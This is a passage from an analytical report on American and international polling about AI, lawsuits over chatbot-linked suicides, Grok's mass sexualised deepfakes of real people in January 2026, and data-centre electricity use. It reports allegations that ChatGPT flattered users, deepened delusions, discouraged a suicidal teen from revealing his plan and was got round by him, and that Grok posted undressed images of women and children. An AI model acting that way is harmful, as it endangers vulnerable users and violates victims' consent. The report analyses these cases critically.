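| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

The 2021 question used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition, so strictly comparable results start in 2022. Pew conducted the 2022 survey in December, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT and before most people had tried it. By the following summer, concern had risen by 14 points, and it has stayed within two points of that level since. Changes of one or two points are not meaningful in surveys of this size.

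Opinion of AI changed quickly, as it would in a moral panic, but it did not change back. The general unease has lasted too long to be a panic, although a steady average does not rule out brief panics about particular cases.

Average concern has been steady, but since 2023 it has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Figures for one age group in one year are less precise than the total, but Gallup found the same trend among young adults using a different question. The share of under-30s who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27 per cent in 2024 to 47 per cent in 2026.

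In Drotner's account of media panics, adults who know little about a new medium worry about its effects on the young. That account fits American adults under 30 poorly, because they know AI well and most of them use chatbots. They might still be wrong about AI, but unfamiliarity does not explain their dislike of it.

Other polls show a less steady trend than Pew's. In Gallup's surveys with Bentley University, 40 per cent of adults thought in 2023 that AI did more harm than good, 31 per cent thought so in 2025, and 39 per cent in 2026. The recent rise therefore returned opinion almost to its 2023 level. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found in April 2025 that 44 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life. In Quinnipiac's poll eleven months later, 55 per cent did. The share expecting more good fell by only four points, while the share with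 no opinion fell by seven. Much of the increase may therefore have come from people forming an opinion for the first time, mostly against AI.

### Agreement across parties

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats when Pew first asked, but in June 2026, as Roser notes, 56 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited, compared with 49 per cent of Republicans. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports a wider split over that danger. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. YouGov's opt-in panel may be biased, but a constant bias distorts a trend less than it distorts a single figure.

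If people had only been responding to new evidence of danger, conservatives should have become at least a little more worried. Politics probably explains part of the gap between them and liberals, since a Republican president has championed the industry. Liberals may have become more worried because they dislike the president, or conservatives may have ignored good evidence because they like him. The figures fit either explanation.

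Even so, Democrats and Republicans agree on a good deal. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that similar shares of both parties told AP-NORC in late September 2026 that keeping AI under human control should be a priority for the government. In the same month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 91 per cent of Americans thought it important to establish guardrails for AI, and that 86 per cent supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

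A moral panic also requires consensus on who is to blame, and Americans are divided on this. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own. The closest thing to a folk devil is the leadership of the AI companies. Some 45 per cent of Americans do not trust these leaders at all, and another 29 per cent trust them "not so much".

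### Before and after September 2026

The warnings that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 reached a huge audience, so polls from before and after them help show how easily opinion moves. Quinnipiac's polls give the best comparison because it asked the same question both times. In March, 55 per cent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53 per cent did. With samples of this kind, a difference of less than about five points could be chance, so the warnings had no visible effect on answers to this question.

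Three polls found that most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, but they don't reliably show whether that concern is growing. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported a figure of 63 per cent in February, and AP-NORC found 64 per cent in late September. However, Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16 per cent did, whereas hardly anyone in the AP-NORC poll gave no opinion. Among people who did have a view, the share saying "too quickly" was 75 per cent in February and 66 per cent in September. It is much more likely that the different answer options produced this drop than that Americans became more relaxed about AI during a month of warnings about extinction. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported a share of 71 per cent in a third poll, conducted by YouGov for *The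 Economist* in May. Depending on which two of the three polls are compared, concern about speed appears to rise, fall or stay about the same.

Opinion about the most serious risks may have changed more. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a poll of 18–21 September in which 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. People could easily become more afraid of a catastrophe without thinking any worse of AI's effect on daily life. The Quinnipiac result does not rule this out, and Quinnipiac asked its question about human survival in September, after the warnings had begun.

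### Questions about extinction

One poll asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight per cent said they were very concerned, 35 per cent somewhat concerned, and 25 per cent not so concerned or not concerned at all. Journalists added the first two figures to get 73 per cent, and International Business Times ran the headline *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

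The words "could potentially" make it easy to say yes. Someone who accepts AI researchers' median estimate in 2023, a 5 per cent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, has good reason to be very concerned, and someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain would give the same answer. The 73 per cent therefore includes people with very different beliefs about the danger, so comparing it with expert forecasts can't show whether the public is exaggerating.

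Some of the answers about human survival may also express unease about AI in general. When Quinnipiac asked in March how concerned people were about AI, without mentioning any particular danger, 38 per cent were very concerned and 42 per cent somewhat concerned. Almost as many were worried about human survival, and the share who were very concerned was identical. Perhaps most people who worry about AI do have extinction in mind, but it seems at least as likely that many respondents gave their overall feeling about AI both times.

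In an online poll for Politico on 13–15 September, the firm Public First asked respondents to rate the risk that AI would destroy humanity. Some 17 per cent thought this was almost certain to happen, 46 per cent thought the risk high or moderate, 15 per cent thought it small, and 7 per cent saw none, according to *大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

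The 63 per cent figure is the sum of the first two groups, and journalists described it in different ways. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described it as the share who fear that AI *could* end humanity. People who see a small risk also think this could happen, and including them raises the figure to 78 per cent. The share who think AI almost certainly *will* end humanity is 17 per cent. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) summarised the same result as two-thirds warning of "moderate risk", which leaves out how many respondents thought the risk was worse than moderate. Sputnik reports the answers without the exact question, so it is unclear whether the question set a time limit.

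People can also tell a pollster that AI is dangerous without treating it as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument carried out in late May and early June, before the September warnings. In it, 27 per cent said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of the 27 per cent who expected extinction, 25 did not name AI.

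Voters who say AI could cause human extinction but rank it low among election issues may not believe it in the way they believe that their rent will go up. They may also rank issues by what politicians can do about them. In AP-NORC's September poll, 39 per cent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. A voter who expects a catastrophe far in the future, or sees no candidate who would prevent it, could sensibly vote on the price of food. In either case, an answer about extinction is poor evidence of how someone will vote or what they would give up.

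Questions that involve a trade-off come closer to measuring how much people value AI safety. In September, Quinnipiac asked whether safety or staying at the forefront of AI innovation mattered more, and 81 per cent chose safety against 14 per cent for innovation. The Politico poll asked people to weigh safer systems against the United States falling behind other countries, and 43 per cent accepted falling behind while 37 per cent preferred to run risks for an American lead. Safety's lead fell from 67 points to six when the question included competition with other countries, although the two polls also drew their samples differently.

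Support for a halt also depends on the alternatives offered, and slowing down seems to be the most popular choice when it is available. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent agreed with pausing the development of more advanced AI and 31 per cent wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent wanted to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that the public wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

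A question about AI alone cannot show whether people fear it more than other dangers. In August 2025, YouGov asked Americans to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Many chose dangers other than AI, with 55 per cent choosing nuclear war, 34 per cent climate change and 26 per cent a pandemic.

### Do people object to every use?

If Americans disliked AI in general, they should have similar views of its different uses. Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect over ten years in thirteen areas, seven in February and March 2026 and six in June and July.

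| Expected effect of AI | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | 57% | 16% |
| Government services | 24% | 31% |
| Education and skills | 29% | 40% |
| The creative arts | 22% | 43% |
| Mental health and well-being | 17% | 48% |
| Children's safety online | 11% | 61% |
| Personal privacy and data security | 6% | 69% |

Pessimism was widespread, with optimists outnumbering pessimists in only one of the thirteen areas, medical research. But people were far more pessimistic about privacy than about government services. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) describes an April Fox News poll of voters in which privacy also ranked near the bottom, with 63 per cent saying that AI hurts it and 13 per cent that it helps. The negative margin on people's daily lives was five points, compared with 21 points among all adults in a Quinnipiac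 poll a month earlier.

Opinion also varies by task within a single field. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) covers eight medical tasks. Of those surveyed, 78 per cent accepted the use of AI to translate for a patient, though most of them wanted a person to do a final check. For decisions on insurance claims, 46 per cent wanted no AI involvement and 5 per cent would let AI decide alone. Asked about their own diagnosis and treatment, 60 per cent were uncomfortable with AI and 30 per cent were comfortable.

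Of the 3,488 people Pew asked these questions, 52 per cent had also said they were more concerned than excited about AI. Since 78 per cent accepted AI as a translator, at least 30 per cent of Americans must be more concerned than excited about AI yet accept this use of it. The wish for a human check also agrees with what Longoni and colleagues found about human oversight.

The share of adults under 30 who thought that AI in medicine would make patients' health worse rose from 29 per cent in 2022 to 45 per cent in 2026. Over the same period the view of the public as a whole hardly changed, and 37 per cent now expect better health and 36 per cent worse. Nothing in medicine obviously accounts for so large a change in one age group. The change could well be spillover from young adults' growing dislike of AI elsewhere, although they may also have used chatbots for medical questions and been disappointed.

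Annenberg's surveys provide better evidence on spillover, because 1,241 people answered both times. Between the spring and summer of 2026, opposition to data centres in respondents' own area rose by 12 points, but the share expecting AI to be bad for the country went from 42 to 39 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance. The sharp rise in opposition to local data centres did not turn more people against AI as a whole in those four months. That may take longer, or require a more shocking harm than a nearby data centre.

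University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) comes closest to measuring broad anti-AI sentiment directly. About half of Americans disagreed that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits. Forty-five per cent expected AI in science and technology to make life better for the average person and 35 per cent expected it to make life worse, although 59 per cent thought it would cross boundaries that should not be crossed.

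### Worried users

Americans are using AI more but remain worried about it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of adults who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51 per cent in April 2025 to 38 per cent in November. Over roughly the same period, the share who told Quinnipiac they had used it to research topics they were curious about rose from 37 to 51 per cent. Only 21 per cent trusted its answers most or almost all of the time. Growth may have slowed since. In Annenberg's surveys, the share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16 to 21 per cent between spring and summer 2026, though summer holidays could explain some of that.

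Rising use of AI does not prove that worry about it is insincere, although defenders of AI sometimes treat it as proof. Someone may use a chatbot because an employer expects it, or find it handy and still fear its effect on children or elections.

Frequent users of AI are less negative about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29 per cent of them expected it to have a good effect on the country and 29 per cent a bad one, whereas the figures were 9 and 54 per cent among people who had not used AI in the past month. Using AI does not necessarily make people less worried about it, since people who like AI are probably more inclined to use it in the first place. Average concern in Pew's surveys did not fall as millions more people took up AI, and concern rose fastest among the young, who use it a great deal. Frequent users and non-users were about equally likely to expect harm to privacy, at 69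 and 68 per cent.

### Opinion outside the United States

In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, the United States and Italy had the highest share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI, at 50 per cent, and South Korea had the lowest, at 16 per cent. Across all the countries, a median of 34 per cent were more concerned than excited, 42 per cent felt both equally, and 16 per cent were more excited than concerned.

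Ipsos found an even wider range in 2024, when it asked whether AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83 per cent agreed, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. Sampling explains part of the gap, because Ipsos interviews people online and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the general population. Chinese citizens may also be more cautious about criticising something their government promotes.

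The 34-point difference between South Korea and the United States is harder to dismiss. South Koreans can use the same chatbots as Americans and read about the same accidents, so the products alone cannot explain it. National politics, the press and trust in regulators probably matter a good deal, as they did when Germany and Britain drew opposite conclusions from Fukushima. Dubèl and colleagues followed a Dutch panel through 2023, the year American concern about AI made its one large jump, and the panel's opinion of ChatGPT was almost the same at the end as at the start.

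## Chatbots and self-harm, and sexual deepfakes

Annenberg's surveys found that far more Americans expect AI to harm mental health and children's online safety than to improve them. Whether they are right depends partly on two harms to individuals, one from chatbots that respond badly to suicidal people and the other from image generators that make fake nudes from people's photographs. The six questions are much harder to answer for chatbots, because a conversation is only one of many things that may lead to a death.

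### The lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. For months he had talked to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users converse with characters designed mostly by other users. In October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had just rehired the founders in a deal worth $2.7 billion. In May 2025 the judge let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead and declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output is constitutionally protected speech.

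The companies agreed to settle in January 2026 and the court dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), so no jury decided what the chatbot had caused. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agreement also covered other families. Character.AI had already stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

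The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT became his "confidant and therapist", and that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, since it already blocked requests for copyrighted material (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* summarises the complaint). They also allege that when Adam wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan where his family would find it, ChatGPT urged him not to. OpenAI answered in November that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times, that he had got round its safeguards, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. Both accounts could be true, because ChatGPT could have repeatedly directed him to seek help and still, on another night, helped him hide his intentions.

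Seven more suits followed on a single day in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide, Fortune (2025) reported. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter users and agree with them. In December the heirs of Suzanne Adams, 83, sued over her killing by her son Stein-Erik Soelberg, who then killed himself. They say ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her, according to Fortune.

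California courts now handle many of these cases together. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the Raines' suit among them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counted twelve by June, and Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number at 33 in December. One of the newest suits concerns Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT. The suit alleges that ChatGPT romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers and agreed to schedule posts for after Mathias's death.

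A central dispute in San Francisco is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable without having been careless, so OpenAI argues that it provides a service. Eight state attorneys general filed suits against the company on 14 October, after Florida's in June (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They accuse it of promising parents a safety it did not deliver. In November another family sued Google, alleging that their thirteen-year-old had used AI to plan suicide (Euronews, *Parents sue Google after 13-year-old allegedly used AI to plan suicide*, 2026).

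The deaths and the conversations were real. Nobody invented these victims, unlike the six men supposedly blinded by LSD, whom a Pennsylvania official made up. But a complaint presents only one side's selection from the chat logs, and 33 lawsuits do not mean 33 deaths. Of the eight cases in the motion that led to the coordination, five were over deaths.

### 1.2 million people a week

The largest estimate of suicidal users comes from OpenAI, whose *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The Australian Psychological Society applied this share to 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people.

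That number is less frightening when compared with how many people are suicidal anyway. In the American government's 2023 survey on drug use and health, about 5 per cent of adults said they had seriously thought about suicide in the past year, and about 1.4 per cent had made a plan. OpenAI's figure covers a week and the survey's covers a year, so comparing them requires an assumption about how long a person stays in danger. If each planner had one episode lasting a week, a fifty-second of the 1.4 per cent would be planning suicide in any given week, and the share would be higher if episodes lasted longer.

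| Length of an episode of suicidal planning | Share of adults in one during a given week |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.03% |
| 4 weeks | 0.11% |
| 6 weeks | 0.16% |
| 13 weeks | 0.35% |

OpenAI's 0.15 per cent is therefore what one would expect from ordinary American adults if an episode lasted five to six weeks and everyone having one mentioned it to ChatGPT every week. Not everyone would, so the figure looks high. But many users are not American adults, and people in trouble may turn to a chatbot more often than others do, which would raise the figure even if the chatbot had harmed no one.

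The detector adds its own errors. OpenAI notes that to catch most dangerous conversations it has to accept some false alarms, as doctors do when they screen for a rare disease. Suppose 0.1 per cent of users were planning suicide, and the detector caught 80 per cent of them but also flagged 0.07 per cent of everybody else. It would flag about 0.15 per cent of users, and nearly half of those would not be planning suicide.

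The same reasoning applies to deaths. About nine people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. If ChatGPT's users died at that rate, about 72,000 of its 800 million users would die by suicide each year, or nearly 1,400 a week. Some of them would have talked to ChatGPT in their last days even if it had never said anything harmful, and lawyers could easily find heartbreaking logs.

The same arithmetic also means that nobody can show the product is harmless. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by one per cent, it would cause about 720 extra deaths a year, too few to detect in any country's statistics. Suicides in the United States have stayed at around 49,000 a year since 2022, and the total varies by hundreds for other reasons. The stable total during the fastest spread of any consumer technology rules out a very large effect, but not one that would be a scandal if a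 drug or a car had caused it.

A more useful number would be how often ChatGPT answers a suicidal person badly. OpenAI said an update had cut the rate of unsatisfactory answers in such conversations by 65 per cent, but did not give the rate itself. If one in a hundred of the 1.2 million still got a bad answer, that would be 12,000 people a week. The clinicians OpenAI hired agreed with one another about whether an answer was acceptable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so even a published rate would be approximate.

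OpenAI did publish scores on conversations that it had chosen for their difficulty. They show how much depends on design.

| Type of conversation | Acceptable answers, August 2025 version | Acceptable answers, October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Delusions and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI wrote both the tests and the fixes, so the results probably overstate the improvement, and it says that the failure rates do not describe ordinary use. Still, OpenAI raised a score from 27 to 92 per cent in under two months, and it could have done so earlier. In *Helping people when they need it most*, it had also admitted that its filters sometimes underrated the severity of a message and let through content they should have blocked. The families' claim that the product had avoidable faults is therefore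 better supported than any claim about how many people those faults killed.

### Delusion and dependence

OpenAI also found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of weekly users, or about 560,000 people. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia alone, nearly five times that share. The count is therefore not evidence of an epidemic of what newspapers have called "AI psychosis".

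The cases themselves are better evidence. A Danish group around the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and reported in 2026 that 38 of them, about one in 1,400, appeared to have come to harm through chatbots, most often because their delusions got worse. The true rate is probably higher, since clinicians who never ask about chatbots won't record their use, but the records cannot show which patients would have got worse anyway. It is easy to see how a chatbot could worsen delusions. Someone who starts to believe that the neighbours are spying on him needs a listener who doubts it, and a chatbot may agree with him instead. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it agreed with users too eagerly.

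For dependence, the closest to a direct test is a 2025 trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different topics, which made little consistent difference. People who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent by the end. However, participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may well choose to use it more. The trial had no group without the chatbot, so it could not show whether using one is worse than not using one.

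Chatbots can also help. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders either used a therapy chatbot or joined a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen by about half among depressed participants who used the chatbot, and by much less among those on the waiting list. Because researchers had trained the chatbot for therapy and monitored its messages, the trial differed greatly from a teenager's unsupervised use of a general chatbot. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, thirty said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. These reports deserve some weight, but the survey could not include users who had died by suicide.

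### What would settle the question

A trial to test whether chatbots increase suicides would be impractically large. At the American rate of about 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year, it would need some six million participants to have a good chance of detecting a 20 per cent increase, and half of them would have to give up chatbots for a year. A trial that measured suicidal thoughts could be much smaller, because they are far more common than deaths. It could also compare safeguards instead of asking people to give up chatbots. For example, one version of a chatbot might end a dangerous conversation and connect the user to a counsellor, while another kept talking and recommended a helpline. Researchers would then ask both groups how they were a month later.

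Another design matches each person who has attempted suicide with several people who have not but who are otherwise similar, including in their history of depression. If the first group had used chatbots more heavily beforehand, or had received worse answers, that would be evidence of harm. The chat logs, which companies hold, matter most here because they record whether suicidal talk began before or after the heavy use, and what the program replied. Sudden changes to a product are also useful. For example, researchers can compare emergency visits by teenagers before and after Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors.

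A court can decide one case without any of this, because it asks what contributed to a particular death. A parent can also object without it that a program should never help a child conceal a plan to die. That objection would stand even if the child had been likely to die anyway.

### Panic or neglect?

An essay in The Philosophical Salon makes a mild version of the argument that the reaction is a moral panic, treating a teenager's attachment to a chatbot as a symptom of older troubles. It is partly right. The users who died were not typical, and telling parents that an ordinary child doing homework with ChatGPT is in mortal danger repeats the mistake of the Leah Betts coverage. But users' earlier troubles do not excuse a chatbot's maker. Even a small share of hundreds of millions of users is a large number of suicidal people, and OpenAI knew they were using ChatGPT.

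Those who see neglect can point to the dates. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after talking to a chatbot on the app Chai for six weeks. The US Federal Trade Commission began to question companies about companion chatbots and children in September 2025, after Setzer and Raine had died. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several families, announced three new suits and quoted a complaint that because OpenAI may talk to children, "I can no longer talk to mine".

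Chatbots have had a good deal of attention compared with similar dangers. By October 2023 the BBC had linked one internet forum, where strangers discuss and encourage suicide, to at least fifty deaths in Britain, and the forum stayed online. This inconsistency is a reason to worry more about the forum, not less about chatbots.

The public argument goes most clearly wrong over the remedy, because it concentrates on children. The coordination motion listed the deaths of five people, aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. A bill that American senators introduced in October 2025 would bar companies from offering companion chatbots to minors, which would not have protected the three adults. It might also cut off some teenagers who benefit. In a 2025 survey, about 13 per cent of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. More than nine in ten of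 those found it helpful, though this doesn't show that the advice was good.

California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, fits the evidence better. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users of any age, adds reminders and other protections for minors, and will make companies report how often they refer users to crisis services. New York has a similar rule. Neither law requires companies to disclose how often their chatbots answer badly, the figure both sides most need.

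### Grok in January 2026

Sexual deepfakes raise fewer difficulties of this kind. On 31 December 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X, shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users flooded Grok's public account on X with requests to undress women and children in real photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

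Two groups estimated how many of these were sexual. The *New York Times* ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000.

| Estimate | Share of images examined | Total |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
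| CCDH, sexualised images of men, women or children | About 65% | 3 million |
| CCDH, sexualised images of children | 101 of 20,000 | 23,000 |

None of these figures is a count of people undressed without their consent. CCDH included anyone in underwear or swimwear and did not look at the requests, so its total mixes altered photographs of real people with images of people Grok invented from a description, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains. The figure for children is based on 101 pictures, and from sampling error alone the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports it as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This overstates the finding, because 23,000 is the midpoint of the estimate and a picture of a child in a swimsuit may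 be vile without meeting the legal definition.

The alarm is still warranted after the corrections. If only one in ten of the 1.8 million images showed a real woman who had not agreed to it, Grok would still have published 180,000 such images in nine days. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, though the comparison is rough because a video takes more work than a picture. Correcting the figures for missing children shrank that problem several hundredfold, but even a tenfold correction here leaves a very large number of images.

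Other figures on harm to children also need careful reading. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received about 485,000 reports connected with AI in the first half of 2025, against 67,000 in all of 2024. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the great majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found abuse images in material collected for training AI, so the increase is very weak evidence of how many new images people were making. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts look at the material themselves, found 3,440 AI-made videos of child abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Better searching could explain part of that rise, but hardly most of it.

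### The victims

Surveys suggest that being the target of a sexual deepfake is uncommon but not extremely rare. In 2025 the American child-protection group Thorn reported that about 6 per cent of the 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 it surveyed said someone had made a deepfake nude of them, and about one in eight said they knew a victim. In a ten-country survey of more than 16,000 adults, published in 2024, 2.2 per cent said they had been victims. If one respondent in fifty answered at random, that could account for about one percentage point of the 2.2. Careless answers are less likely to explain Thorn's 6 per cent, though it also comes from an online survey.

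Victims describe shame, fear and withdrawal from school or work, much as people do when someone circulates real intimate pictures of them. Some have died, including a sixteen-year-old in Kentucky who killed himself in 2025 after blackmailers threatened him with an AI-generated nude. No study shows that deepfakes have raised the number of suicides, but making such a picture without consent is wrong whether or not they have. One woman wrote "I didn't give you my permission" to Grok's account under a picture of herself.

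Causation is simple here because the picture of the woman would not exist without Grok. The timing also fits, as the volume of images rose about fourteenfold when the craze began and fell sharply after 8 January, when X limited image-making on the site to paying users. A week later X said it would no longer let people put real people in revealing clothing, although the separate Grok app still allowed it. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that Grok was still hosting explicit deepfakes.

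### A narrow ban, late

Official concern about sexual deepfakes came years after the harm began. An app called DeepNude, which turned photographs of women into fake nudes, appeared in 2019, and in 2023 boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used a similar app on photographs of more than twenty girls from local schools. Most American states had long punished people who shared real intimate pictures without consent, but Congress did not cover fake ones until the Take It Down Act of May 2025. That law also gives platforms 48 hours to remove such images after a victim complains. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to this remedy without denying the harm, arguing that platforms in a hurry would take down lawful material too.

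The European Union added a ban on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material to its AI Act in July 2026, and the ban has applied since 2 December. A ban suits nudification apps unusually well because they have hardly any legitimate use, so other people lose almost nothing. No one can remove the harmful part of a chatbot as neatly, because the same attentive replies that comfort one lonely person may feed another's delusion.

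The ban's popular name suggests a small app in an app store, but Grok is a general image generator on a huge social network. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the Digital Services Act, which already obliges large platforms to deal with risks their services create. The European Commission has been investigating X under that law. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom (2026) warned platforms in September that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against illegal intimate images, and in October it was still issuing updates on its own Grok investigation. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh says for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch that the problem on X extends well beyond Grok, and that X blocked the group's research into such images. If he is right, a regulator that watches only Grok will miss many of the victims, and outsiders will struggle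 to count them.

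## Data centres and jobs

When Grok makes an image undressing a woman, she can point to the image as evidence of harm. It is harder to tell whether AI is to blame when a family's electricity bill rises or a graduate cannot find a first job, because each has several possible causes. National figures can also hide what has happened to one region or age group. This applies equally to employment and to data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI and most of the internet.

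### Electricity and household bills

American data centres used 192 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 4.7 per cent of the national total, according to *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026). Smith, Hubbard and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre, calculated this from sales of servers and chips and the power each type draws. The figure covers every kind of data centre except those that mine cryptocurrency, so it includes film streaming and office email as well as AI. Worldwide, electricity demand from data centres grew by 17 per cent in 2025, while all electricity demand grew by 3 per cent, according to *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body.

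| Electricity used by data centres | Latest estimate | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| United States (Smith and colleagues) | 192 TWh in 2024, 4.7% of the total | 649 TWh, 11.8% (range 9.5% to 15.3%) |
| World (IEA) | 485 TWh in 2025 | 950 TWh, about 3% |

Even current electricity use is disputed. The clean-energy news site Canary Media cites a report that American data centres used nearly 313 terawatt-hours in 2025. That would be almost two-thirds of the IEA's world total, but the agency put the American share at 45 per cent in 2024. The two counts probably define a data centre differently. Forecasts are less certain still. Smith and colleagues found that assuming AI servers work harder, and draw more power when idle, raises their 2030 figure by a fifth. In their central forecast, data centres account for a third of the growth in American electricity demand up to 2030.

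National totals don't show how household bills have changed, though, and the evidence on bills is mixed. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which utilities largely fund, estimated that the growth of data centres between 2015 and 2024 slightly lowered average American electricity rates, as Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Have Data Centers Caused Electricity Rate Increases?* (2026) reports. EPRI's *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) explains that costs per unit fall as demand grows. Wires and power stations cost much the same however much people use them, so a large new customer on a grid with spare capacity pays part of the fixed costs that other customers would otherwise pay. EPRI also points out that prices in California rose by 40 per cent between 2019 and 2024, mainly because of wildfires, although few data centres opened there. *Understanding the Drivers of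 Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the consultancy E3, cites a Georgia Tech paper that found a small average increase in rates in some counties after their first data centre arrived.

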